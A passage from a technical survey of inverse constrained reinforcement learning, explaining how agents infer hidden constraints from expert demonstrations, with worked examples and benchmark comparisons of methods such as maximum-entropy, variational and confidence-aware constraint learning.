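In the exponential model, demonstrations give very little evidence about whether an unattractive place is forbidden. Suppose a forbidden route earns 7 units less than the only other route. At β = 1, an unconstrained expert would take it on 0.09% of trips, so the observer needs about 7,600 demonstrations to gain 6.9 nats of evidence, enough to offset a prior of 1 in 1,000. At β = 2, the observer needs 8.3 million, so a more competent expert reveals less about such places. The greedy algorithm missed the ban on moving up and left, and some of the obstacle's cells, because the demonstrations gave too little evidence of them.

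If nobody has a reason to cross a flower bed in the far corner of a park, the inferred constraint set C will not contain it. This omission causes no harm until the task changes. If an ice-cream stand opens on the other side, an agent using C will walk through the flower bed to reach it.

### A preference that looks like a prohibition

An error in the assumed reward can lead the observer to infer constraints that don't exist. Suppose a walker can go home through an underpass, with reward −4, or along a river, with reward −5. The observer knows these rewards but doesn't know that the walker enjoys the view of the river. At β = 1, the observer expects the walker to use the underpass on 73% of trips. If the walker takes the river path on all of ten trips, adding a constraint that forbids the underpass raises the log-likelihood by 13.1 nats, enough to raise the constraint's probability from a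 prior of 1 in 1,000 to a posterior of 99.8%.

The table shows how often this would happen if the underpass were open all along.

| Value of the view to the walker | True share of trips through the underpass | Chance that 10 trips all avoid it | Chance that 100 trips all avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.000002 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.28 | 0.000003 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 0.51 |

More recordings solve the problem if the walker's preference is mild, because the walker will eventually use the underpass, which rules out the ban. If the preference is strong, more recordings usually make the problem worse. A hundred river walks in a row would raise the gain to 131 nats, even though the underpass is still open. If the river then floods, an agent that uses C will conclude there is no way home.

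*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* describes a similar problem with its own method, which uses a reference controller in place of a reward. If the expert departs from this controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the method treats the safe states that only the controller visits as forbidden.

### Several tasks under one constraint

If a constraint holds for every task, demonstrations of one task can correct errors in what we infer from another. Suppose some people in the building with the corridor have to fetch things from the cupboard. They enter the corridor's mouth and come back, which rules out a ban on the mouth but leaves the hole as a candidate constraint.

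*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* extends its two-player method to several tasks by giving each task its own policy, reward and multiplier, but using one cost function for all of them. Every expert must be safe under this shared cost function.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with invisible walls, which the robot could pass through for a penalty. Ten tasks led from starting points on the left to different goals on the right. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, but one trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze.

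They also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs by taking the average or the maximum, but neither worked. The maximum's failure isn't surprising, since it keeps every false wall that any network predicts. The minimum, which opens a cell if any network marks it as open, would have been a more natural choice, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

How many tasks are enough? The paper assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. To estimate the average difference in cost between the learner and the expert to within ε, for every candidate constraint at once, it needs about

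log(M/δ) × (2T)²/ε²

tasks, up to a constant factor. Here M is the number of candidates, δ is the permitted chance of failure and T is the number of steps in an episode. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, 100 steps and ε = 5, this gives about 16,000 tasks. The maze needed only ten, so the bound is more useful for showing that longer episodes require more tasks than for planning an experiment.

More tasks don't automatically correct an error in the reward. If the walker enjoys the river on every errand, each one will look like evidence that the underpass is closed. The observer needs tasks where the river path is too long a detour for the view to make up for.

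### What exact identification requires

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints* also gives a condition for recovering a cost function exactly, up to its scale. How often a policy uses each state-action pair defines a point in a space with |S| × |A| dimensions. A limit on expected cost is a flat boundary in this space, and enough independent points on the boundary determine where it lies. The condition requires |S| × |A| optimal expert policies, all of them held back by the constraint. On the 9×9 grid with eight actions, that would be 648 experts with suitably different tasks. The paper describes this condition as too strong for realistic problems and argues that acting safely on the tasks an agent is likely to face is enough.

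Even this many experts may not be enough if episodes continue forever with discounting. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) discusses potential shaping, which works like a charge for entering a district and a matching refund for leaving it. It changes every policy's total by the same amount, so comparing policies can't reveal it. The paper considers shaping of rewards, but the same algebra applies to costs. This is less of a problem for hard constraints, because a refund is a negative cost and their costs can't be negative.

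Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mainly study the reverse of constraint inference, where the observer knows the constraints and wants to learn the reward. They prove that, with an entropy bonus and a constraint that some policies satisfy strictly, some fixed penalty λc gives the same best policy as the constraint. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't distinguish the penalty from the constraint.

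In one example, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, but may choose the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, it would choose that action 88% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the limit concludes that the rewards differ by log 3, or 1.10, instead of 2.

The same example shows that the inferred constraint depends on the reward the observer assumes. An observer who correctly assumes a reward difference of 2 between the actions infers a penalty of 0.90 on the better one. An observer who assumes a difference of 3 infers a penalty of 1.90, and one who assumes 1.10 infers no constraint. All three combinations of reward and penalty fit the behaviour perfectly, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the assumed reward is right.

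They also tested, on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, what happens when an observer learns a reward while ignoring the constraints. The observer knew the expert's exact behaviour. The error in the table is the total difference between how often the expert and the observer use each state-action pair, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Treatment of the constraints | Cells that may have a reward | Error under the same constraints | Error after removing the constraints |
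|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20 on the edge | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Included | all 36 | practically 0 | 0.02 |
| Ignored | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ignored | all 36 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

When the observer ignored the constraints and allowed a reward in every cell, the learned reward reproduced the expert's behavior well in the original setting but performed worst once the constraints were removed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works under all constraint limits and slightly different dynamics only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. They also show how to guarantee this by restricting the possible rewards so that no combination of them can have the same effect as a constraint or a shaping term.

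The same idea could help with constraint inference. When there are only two ways home, a preference for the river and a ban on the underpass can produce the same choices. Suppose there is also a main road with reward −6. If the underpass is closed and the view is worth nothing, the walker takes the river path on 73% of trips and the road on 27%. If the underpass is open and the view is worth 6, the walker takes the river path on 99% of trips. Ten river walks in a row are therefore 21 times as probable with the preference as with the ban.

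Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't use this evidence, because its list contains no preferences. It would infer that the underpass is closed, and then that the road is too. A designer who sees the algorithm rule out every route but one should therefore check whether the expert simply prefers that route.

### Choosing where to look

Yue and colleagues reduce errors by letting the learner choose which states to explore. In each state it visits, the learner observes what happens after its own action and what the expert would do there. Their first algorithm explores where the cost is most uncertain. Their second considers only policies that could still be optimal, given the current estimates of reward and cost.

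The first algorithm needs a number of samples at most proportional to |S| × |A| / ε², where ε is the permitted error. The bound also grows rapidly as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and as the smallest nonzero advantage approaches 0. Actions that would have earned the expert only slightly more are therefore the hardest to learn about. On the four grids, the second algorithm needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies, including random and maximum-entropy exploration.

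Observing what the expert does in a state that no demonstration visits can be very informative. For example, an expert who starts in the mouth of the corridor and walks to the cupboard shows that the mouth is allowed. But someone has to put the expert there, or at least ask what the expert would do, which isn't possible with old recordings. These observations also don't reveal forbidden cells that offer no advantage, because the method assigns them no penalty even when given the expert's exact policy.

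### Learning from better variants of safe trajectories

Zhang and colleagues generate their higher-reward variants by making small random changes to the expert's actions. They keep a variant if its predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, exceeds the original's. They prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, such a variant must break the constraint in at least one step, like the better trajectories that Chou and colleagues sampled.

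The proof doesn't show which step breaks the constraint. The training method raises the average cost over the whole variant, so it also penalises harmless steps on the way to the forbidden one. In the corridor, it would penalise the mouth as well as the hole unless a demonstration passed through the mouth. This was less of a problem in the reported tests, where most states in the selected variants were forbidden.

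In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from trajectories that may break the constraint. However, the test marked the 15% of the map with the highest cost as forbidden for every method, so it measured how well each method located the forbidden region but not how well it estimated its size.

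When a planner used the learned maps, violations occurred on 4–9% of time steps, down from 14–21% with ICSDICE. Some of the remaining violations came from the controller cutting corners, which it did on up to 6% of steps even with the true map.

On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on one of the two four-legged robots, from 88 to 3 violations per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by about 10%. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 transitions from other policies.

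These results show that safe demonstrations can reveal a lot about attractive violations near the expert's path. They don't address the error with the river view, because the method selects variants by the assumed reward. If a small change of direction leads into the underpass, that variant has a higher assumed reward than the walker's path, and the method wrongly infers that the underpass is forbidden.

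## Scarce, mixed or rule-breaking demonstrations

Suppose a city closes a bridge, and a camera records 100 of a driver's trips to work. The bridge has reward −4 and the ring road has reward −6. The driver takes the ring road 99 times and crosses the closed bridge once. That one crossing reduces the likelihood of the true constraint to zero, so the observer must conclude that the bridge is open. But if it were open, a driver with β = 1 would use it on 88% of trips, and the probability of the recorded trips would be only about 3 × 10⁻⁹².

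### Making room for violations

A small change repairs the likelihood. Assume that on each trip the driver ignores the constraints with probability ε and otherwise respects them:

P(τ|C) = (1 − ε) × P_C(τ) + ε × P_∅(τ),

where P_C is the maximum-entropy model with the constraints and P_∅ is the model without them. Compared with having no constraint, a trip that respects C becomes (1 − ε)/(1 − m) + ε times as probable, where m is the eliminated mass, and a trip that breaks C becomes ε times as probable. At ε = 0.01, closing the bridge gains 205 nats, compared with 213 under the hard likelihood if the driver had never crossed. At ε = 0.001 the gain is still 204, so the exact value hardly matters here.

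A violation matters more when the constraint is weak. At ε = 0.01, each violation lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. If a constraint eliminates 9.5% of the probability, each trip that respects it adds only 0.1 nats, so one violation cancels the evidence from about 47 other trips. The greedy algorithm would also have to keep candidates that appear in a few demonstrations. It might then forbid a place that the expert, for some harmless reason, rarely uses.

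A constraint network's output ζ never quite reaches 0, so the network makes a similar allowance, though it wasn't designed to. The table shows the bridge's best-fitting ζ for different drivers when β = 1 and ζ is 1 everywhere else.

| Share of trips over the closed bridge | Best-fitting ζ | Gain per trip over an open bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0014 | 2.05 nats |
| 20% | 0.034 | 1.23 nats |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.43 nats |
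| 80% | 0.54 | 0.03 nats |

At 80% there is almost no sign of a constraint left, because a driver with an open bridge would cross only slightly more often.

As with the fitted penalty on the lawn, an agent that samples from the model with ζ = 0.034 repeats the driver's violation on 20% of its trips. The version with ε models the rule separately from the slips, so an agent can obey C and ignore ε.

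### The violation study

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of violations on simulated robots with a limit on their x-coordinate. The researchers added random actions to the experts' behavior so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained a forbidden state-action pair. As this share rose, the agents trained on the demonstrations broke the rule significantly more often and earned less reward before their first violation. Performance declined most with the binary classifier and the baseline adapted from GAIL. Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method was the most robust of the four methods tested, but its performance also dropped markedly at 80%.

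However, that method's agent had already broken the rule in 40% of test runs on the running robot after learning from clean demonstrations, so its results had less room to get worse. The percentages in the study also count trajectories rather than steps, so a single bad step counts as much as a long stay beyond the limit.

Random slips are probably easier to handle than deliberate violations. People who break a rule on purpose usually do so where they gain the most from it, which is also where the likelihood provides the strongest evidence for a constraint. Random actions also make the expert worse at the task, so part of the drop may come from poor driving rather than rule-breaking.

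### What later methods do about it

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) identifies a related problem, even with clean demonstrations. The two terms of the constraint network's gradient conflict where the policy and the expert visit the same states, and in a finite sample they rarely cancel exactly. This slows training and can make the network classify safe states that the expert visited as forbidden. As its title suggests, the paper addresses this by treating only the demonstrations as labelled examples. This is reasonable when the experts are careful, but it further increases the influence of any demonstration that breaks the rules.

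Gaurav and colleagues argue that their soft constraints can allow for occasional violations and sensor noise. But the observer still has to know the budget, which must be large enough to cover the violations.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use rule-breaking demonstrations as evidence. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The model then gives the probability that a demonstration i from a better group is preferred to a demonstration j from a worse one as

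exp(βR̄ᵢ − M) / (exp(βR̄ᵢ − M) + exp(βR̄ⱼ)),

where R̄ is the average reward per step, including the unknown penalties, and M is a margin that the person sets for each pair of groups. With a margin of 2 at β = 1, the better demonstration needs an advantage of 2 just to reach a probability of 50%. A large margin between "good" and "very bad" therefore leads the method to infer a large penalty. In one of their tests, a moving point had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100.

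This likelihood keeps β and the exponential of the reward, but it compares two trajectories at a time instead of summing over all of them. It therefore needs no partition function and no new policy for each set of penalties. The method searches by random sampling, switching individual constraints on or off and changing their penalties. However, someone has to recognise the violations. If the ranking is fully consistent, larger penalties keep raising the likelihood, so the demonstrations alone don't determine how large the penalties should be.

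### From one constraint to a distribution

When there are too few demonstrations, experts can miss permitted places by chance, and the user can't tell from a single best C which prohibitions rest on little evidence. In *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar instead infer a probability distribution over constraints. They say their method can learn from partial trajectories, separate state-action pairs and suboptimal demonstrations.

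*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to continuous states with a variational method, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs two positive numbers, u and v, which define a Beta distribution over the value of ζ, between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean u/(u + v) and narrows as u + v grows. Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. An ordinary constraint network would output 0.9 in both cases.

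Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

E_q[log P(D|ζ)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the learned distribution of ζ. Raising this bound brings q closer to the true posterior. The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood from before, averaged over values of ζ drawn from q, so the method still has to train a policy to estimate the partition function.

The KL term is a regulariser that replaces Anwar and colleagues' penalty on 1 − ζ and also controls how wide the distributions are. With a Beta(9,1) prior, for example, the term is 5.8 nats for a pair with a uniform distribution and 21.7 nats for a pair with a Beta(1,9) distribution, under which the pair is probably forbidden. The network should therefore forbid a pair only if this raises the likelihood enough to outweigh the increase in the KL term.

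In practice, the method sums the KL term over the state-action pairs in the data, so a pair that appears twice counts twice. The term therefore grows with the number of demonstrations, whereas a true prior would count once and lose influence as demonstrations accumulate.

The agent then has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, which makes it more cautious. It generally did better than the older methods on clean demonstrations, but it was less robust than the ordinary maximum-entropy network in the violation study. This isn't too surprising, because the distribution describes uncertainty about ζ, while every demonstrated step still counts in the likelihood as evidence that the step is allowed.

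Liu and colleagues describe another response to scarce data, by Xu and Liu (2024). Their method estimates the network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it. It also generates trajectories by recombining recorded steps, adding the feasible ones to the expert's data and the infeasible ones to the policy's. This may keep the network from behaving erratically between recorded points, but recombined steps can't show whether a corridor that nobody entered is open.

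### Asking for a level of confidence

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods average over the distribution, so the user cannot control the risk that the constraint is too loose. Their method takes demonstrations and a confidence level κ, such as 90%, and returns a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with probability κ. The user can also specify how much reward the agent should earn and learn whether the demonstrations are sufficient for both goals.

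The method treats ζ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and describes the uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution. A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration, and each comparison adds up to one count for "feasible" and up to one for "infeasible". The method then uses the value that the true fraction exceeds with probability κ.

For example, if a trajectory fully resembles eight demonstrations, adding the counts to a uniform Beta(1,1) prior gives Beta(9,1). At κ = 90%, the method uses a ζ of 0.77, below the mean of 0.9. With eighty such demonstrations, it uses 0.97. The constraint loosens as evidence accumulates, which lets the agent earn more reward.

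This value replaces ζ(τ) in the maximum-entropy likelihood and, unlike ζ(τ), does not have to be a product over steps. The exponential of the reward, the partition function and the importance weights stay.

The likelihood doesn't guarantee that the method delivers the confidence requested through κ, so this has to be tested experimentally. A higher κ lowers ζ for given counts, but training can adjust the counts until ζ fits the demonstrations as before. Only the limit of one count per demonstration prevents training from fully offsetting the higher κ.

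Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on two motorway tasks and five simulated robots with random disturbances, repeating each experiment 50 times. At a confidence level κ of 70%, the agents' violation rate fell below 30% during training on every robot task except the pendulum. On the walking robot, they used 150 demonstrations and set κ to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward, and the violation rate stayed within 1 − κ at every setting. With κ fixed at 80%, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% whether they used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

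These results are useful, but a violation rate doesn't show whether the method reaches the confidence the user asked for. Suppose the learned constraint is slightly too loose in every run, and the agent exploits this in one episode out of ten. The violation rate is then 10%, even though the constraint is never as strict as the true one. A direct test would repeat the inference on many sets of demonstrations and count how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

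(The paper's own example gets the direction wrong. It promises a distance d between cars such that the true minimum safe distance is at least d in 90% of cases. For safety, the true minimum should be at most d.)

The check for sufficient demonstrations can also be wrong. If the agent earns too little reward, the method calls for more demonstrations, but the true constraint may make the desired reward impossible. Comparing each policy trajectory with every demonstration is also slow. The robot experiments took about 80 hours on average on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

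Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes infallible experts and can't guarantee that an agent will never break the rules. The method addresses scarce demonstrations but not bad ones, so data from 300 drivers who all follow too closely would lead it to infer, with high confidence, a minimum following distance that is too short.

### Several kinds of demonstrator

A traffic dataset contains hurried and relaxed drivers, cars and lorries. If their rewards differ, fitting one model to all of them can exaggerate the evidence for a constraint. Suppose half of a group of walkers prefer a grass path and half prefer a rocky one. Each walker's preferred path has reward 0 and the other has reward −4. A third path, through shallow water, has reward −1 for everyone, and nobody takes it on ten recorded walks.

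With the correct two rewards, a walker at β = 1 takes the water path 27% of the time if it is open, so the ten walks give 3.1 nats of evidence that it is closed. An observer who assigns everyone the average reward expects the water path on 58% of walks if it is open, because grass and rocks both have reward −2, so the same walks give 8.6 nats. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability that the path is closed is 2% under the correct rewards and 84% under the average reward.

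If the demonstrators have different constraints, pooling their demonstrations leads the method to infer too few. For example, if a bridge is closed to lorries but open to cars, a single car crossing it rules out the ban for everyone, so an agent driving a lorry would use the bridge.

Liu and colleagues describe a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) for this second case. It learns how often each type of demonstrator uses each state-action pair, assigns every trajectory to the most likely type, and trains a separate ζ for each type with the maximum-entropy gradient. But because it groups people by behavior, it may separate walkers who have different tastes but are subject to the same rules, and infer a separate set of constraints for each group.

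*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) includes a maximum-entropy baseline for experts who have different rewards but share a constraint. It fits a separate reward for each expert and one shared term for the constraint. If both parts can use the same features, the data don't determine which part explains behavior common to all the experts. For example, if every expert avoids water as if it carried a penalty of 5, the likelihood is the same whether the shared term is −5 and the individual terms are 0, or the reverse. The starting values and learning rates then determine how much of the penalty is attributed to the constraint.

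The paper's main method avoids this problem by not learning rewards. According to Liu and colleagues, it classifies a policy as safe only if the policy's average features are a weighted mixture of those in the demonstrations. The method is cautious but can perform very badly on a new task that requires something no expert did.

### A mixture with shared prohibitions

In May 2026, Shah and colleagues presented a multi-objective method that learns several rewards and one shared set of hard constraints from unlabelled demonstrations. It assumes K types of expert, where type k makes up a share πₖ of the population and has its own reward Rₖ. The probability of a trajectory that respects C is

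P(τ|C) = Σ πₖ exp(Rₖ(τ)) / Zₖ(C),

where the sum runs over the types. This keeps the original likelihood but gives each type its own partition function. The method repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Set each πₖ to the average of these probabilities.
3. Improve each type's reward by ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with each trajectory weighted by its probability of belonging to that type.
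4. Add forbidden states greedily, choosing among states that no expert visited, until the likelihood improves by less than a threshold.

The main experiment used a small grid where water was forbidden, and mixed ten trajectories from an expert who likes grass with ten from one who likes rocks. The method recovered the water cells and the two preferences, but it also forbade several harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

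On a 5×5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for an earlier likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' network. If all the outputs were yes or no, these errors would average 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. It took more than twice as long as the earlier likelihood method but less than a tenth as long as the network.

However, the mixture probably doesn't account for most of this improvement. In a separate test over 50 random sets of mixed demonstrations, Shah and colleagues ran their method with one type and with two. The error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, so the one-type version did about as well as the method's headline result. The F1 score, which combines the share of inferred prohibitions that are true with the share of true prohibitions that the method finds, was 0.891 with one type and 0.907 with two. Learning the reward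 from the demonstrations, which both versions do, may matter more than separating the experts.

The grass and rocks example suggests why. When the water path is closed, the averaged reward and the correct mixture both predict that half of the walks go over grass and half over rocks. Their predictions differ much more when the water path is open.

When rewards and constraints are learned together, either can also explain the same evidence. In the test, the method learned that both experts dislike water and that water is forbidden. A ban eliminates less probability when the learned dislike is larger, so a few more reward updates before step 4 could leave a real prohibition below the threshold.

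Shah and colleagues point out that the user must choose K in advance and that the method can't represent soft constraints. The method is also as fragile as the original likelihood when an expert breaks a rule. A natural fix would be to add a type that ignores C to the mixture. That type's share would play the role of ε, and step 2 could estimate it along with the other shares.

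## Measured performance on common benchmarks

Most researchers who invented these methods tested them in environments they had designed, using demonstrations they had produced, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2023) was the first attempt at a common benchmark. It defined seven tasks and tested four methods on all of them.

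### Seven tasks with a known answer

Scoring a method requires knowing the true constraint. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers set themselves, so the researchers chose the constraints and trained artificial experts to obey them. They used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and assigned a cost of 1 to each step that broke a constraint. They then ran the experts and kept only the trajectories without violations.

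Five of the tasks use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and limit the robot's x-coordinate. The limit always lies in the direction where an agent unaware of it would earn more. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker have a wall at x = −3, which the 2021 experiments also used for HalfCheetah and Ant. Swimmer moves more easily forwards, so it must stay below x = 0.5. In the fifth task, a cart balances a pole for up to 100 steps. The cart earns 0.1 per step at or to the right of x = 0, and the reward rises to 1 per step at x = −0.01, but the cart must not go beyond −0.015, so the best place to balance is a strip 0.005 wide.

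The other two tasks use HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The researchers cut the recordings into 3,041 short scenarios. In each, the agent controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. It observes 76 features, such as its speed and the distances to nearby cars, and has to reach its destination in time without hitting anything or leaving the road. One task adds a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars.

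These limits are rather loose. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s were also tested, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster when the scenario began. Gaps of 40 and 60 metres were tested too, but even the experts often left the road to keep that distance. The benchmark can show whether a method finds a rule, but an agent that follows the 20-metre rule perfectly would still be tailgating. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, 20 metres is a gap of 0.67 seconds, while the recommended two-second gap is 60 metres.

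The benchmarks use two scores. The violation rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent breaks the true rule at least once. The feasible reward is the reward the agent earns before it first breaks the rule.

### The first comparison

The four methods were Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy network, the benchmark researchers' own variational method, the binary classifier, and the baseline adapted from GAIL. Each table cell gives the violation rate and, after the slash, the feasible reward.

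| Task | Maximum entropy | Variational | Binary classifier | GAIL baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 | 47% / 870 | 0% / 3,480 |
| Ant | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 7,210 |
| Pendulum | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 | 58% / 5.7 | 100% / 0.9 |
| Walker | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 | 0% / 49 | 0% / 28 |
| Swimmer | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 | 84% / 141 | 42% / 578 |
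| Highway speed | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 | 33% / −0.3 | 14% / −19 |
| Highway distance | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 | 33% / 3.8 | 19% / −17 |

The variational method earned the highest reward on four tasks, and the maximum-entropy method did so on Walker and on the highway with a speed limit, although its lead on the highway isn't statistically significant. The maximum-entropy method violated the constraint in most episodes on the pendulum and Swimmer.

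The GAIL baseline had the lowest or joint-lowest violation rate on six of the seven tasks, so it would rank first by violations alone, but it also had the lowest reward on five of them. On the highway, its car left the road far more often than the others did, and a car that soon leaves the road has little time to speed or follow too closely.

The pendulum results are worse than they look, because none of the four methods did as well as a cart that balanced at x = 0 for all 100 steps, which would earn 10 without breaking the rule. So none gained anything from the extra reward on the left.

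Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds on the robots and three on the highway. Their significance tests compare test episodes for one seed at a time and then average the p-values. These tests show whether two trained agents differ, but give little indication of how much a method's results would change if someone trained it again.

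The 40% violation rate on HalfCheetah seems to contradict the original 2021 experiments, where the maximum-entropy method matched the expert. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Anwar and colleagues counted violations per time step, while the benchmark counts every episode with at least one. If violations happened independently in 0.05% of steps, the rate per step would round to zero, but 39% of 1,000-step episodes would contain one. Real violations probably cluster, since a robot that has crossed the wall tends to stay behind it for a while, so the scoring may not explain all of the difference.

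### Noise and two rules at once

The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the robots' transitions, with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Performance generally held up until the standard deviation reached about 0.1. Moderate noise lowered the violation rates of the maximum-entropy method and the binary classifier. The researchers attribute this to both methods learning stricter constraints under noise. If that is right, the lower violation rates may come from less accurate constraints.

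The noise did less damage than one might expect from a formula that holds only for deterministic transitions. Its distribution is the same whatever the robot does, so no action gives a better chance of a lucky transition. The policy also trains in the noisy simulator, where it can't control the noise. Baert and colleagues' grid was a harder test of the deterministic assumption, and the older methods failed there once random moves became frequent. The amounts of noise are difficult to compare between robots. A standard deviation of 0.1 is small next to the three units between the origin and HalfCheetah's wall, but it is 20 times the width of the pendulum's strip.

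Later studies used stronger noise. Subramanian and colleagues set its standard deviation to 0.2 on the five robots. They report that their confidence-aware method, set to 70% confidence, had fewer violations and higher reward than all four methods in the table. Liu and colleagues describe a robust optimisation method by Xu and Liu that did best under several kinds of noise, including adversarial noise.

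One of the benchmark's highway tests uses an expert trained to respect both the speed limit and the minimum gap. The methods broke each rule about as often as when it was the only one, but they earned much less reward. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even a driver who knows both rules has fewer ways to make progress. The rest could come from a network that forbids too much when it represents two limits, but we can't tell from the scores how large that part is.

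### What goes into a score

Both scores measure a policy, not the constraint used to train it. When an agent breaks the rule, the learned constraint may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to satisfy a correct one. According to the benchmark paper, Lagrangian training is sensitive to the initial multiplier and the learning rate, and may fail to recover the expert's policy even when the learned constraint is exactly right.

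The benchmark results include a useful reference agent, trained with the true constraint and the same optimiser. If this agent broke the speed limit in 20% of episodes and an agent with a learned constraint did so in 31%, errors in the learned constraint would account for only about 11 percentage points of the latter's violation rate. However, the reference agent appears only in the training curves, not in the main results table.

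The two scores also overlap, because feasible reward stops accumulating at the first violation. An agent that earns 10 per step and breaks the rule after 100 steps scores 1,000, while a more cautious agent that earns 4 per step and lasts 1,000 steps scores 4,000. When a cautious method leads on both scores, as Subramanian and colleagues' method did, part of its lead in reward may only reflect its lead in safety.

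The demonstrations don't match the likelihood's assumptions either. An expert trained by PPO tends to settle on one good way of doing the task instead of using them all, so the absence of the others counts as evidence that they are forbidden. The experts also weren't optimal, since the inference methods earned more reward than they did on some easier tasks. This makes the test more realistic than Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment, but when the maximum-entropy method does badly, we don't know whether the cause is the model of the expert, the network or the optimiser.

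A method can get a low violation rate by forbidding too much. The researchers checked for this on four 7×7 grids, where they could compare the learned and true constraints cell by cell. The maximum-entropy, variational and binary-classifier agents behaved much like the expert, but in most settings the methods forbade more cells than the true constraint did. The researchers conclude that the regularisers meant to keep the constraint small in the maximum-entropy and variational methods have only a limited effect.

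On the robot and highway benchmarks, as in Anwar and colleagues' original tests, the scores would usually not show that a method had forbidden permitted behavior unless the agent was given a new task under the same rule. Grid benchmarks could also report the share of permitted cells that the method does not mark as forbidden.

Each true constraint is a simple limit on one quantity. Finding the one feature that matters among 76, and the right threshold for it, is still difficult, but the tasks don't test whether a method can learn the shape of an obstacle or a rule that depends on the weather. Liu and colleagues describe later versions that add limits on a robot's speed and angular velocity.

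### SafeQIL and human demonstrations

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with the maximum-entropy and variational methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, another collection of simulated robots. A simple robot has to reach a goal among obstacles in PointGoal1 and stay within a boundary in PointCircle2. A car has to press buttons in CarButton1 and push an object in CarPush2. A person steered the robots with a keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations of each task, all with zero safety cost.

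The comparison includes two configurations of the maximum-entropy method. The first is the best of the method's three original configurations. Because it trains for relatively few steps, the second uses the settings that worked best for the variational method. The imitation baseline learns only to resemble the demonstrations. The table gives the average reward per episode and, after the slash, the average total cost, so a long violation counts for more than a short one. The averages cover three seeds with 40 test episodes each.

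| Task | Person | SafeQIL | Maximum entropy, original settings | Maximum entropy, borrowed settings | Variational | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 23.2 / 63 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 28.4 / 178 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| CarButton1 | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | 0.3 / 222 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
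| CarPush2 | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | 0.0 / 203 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

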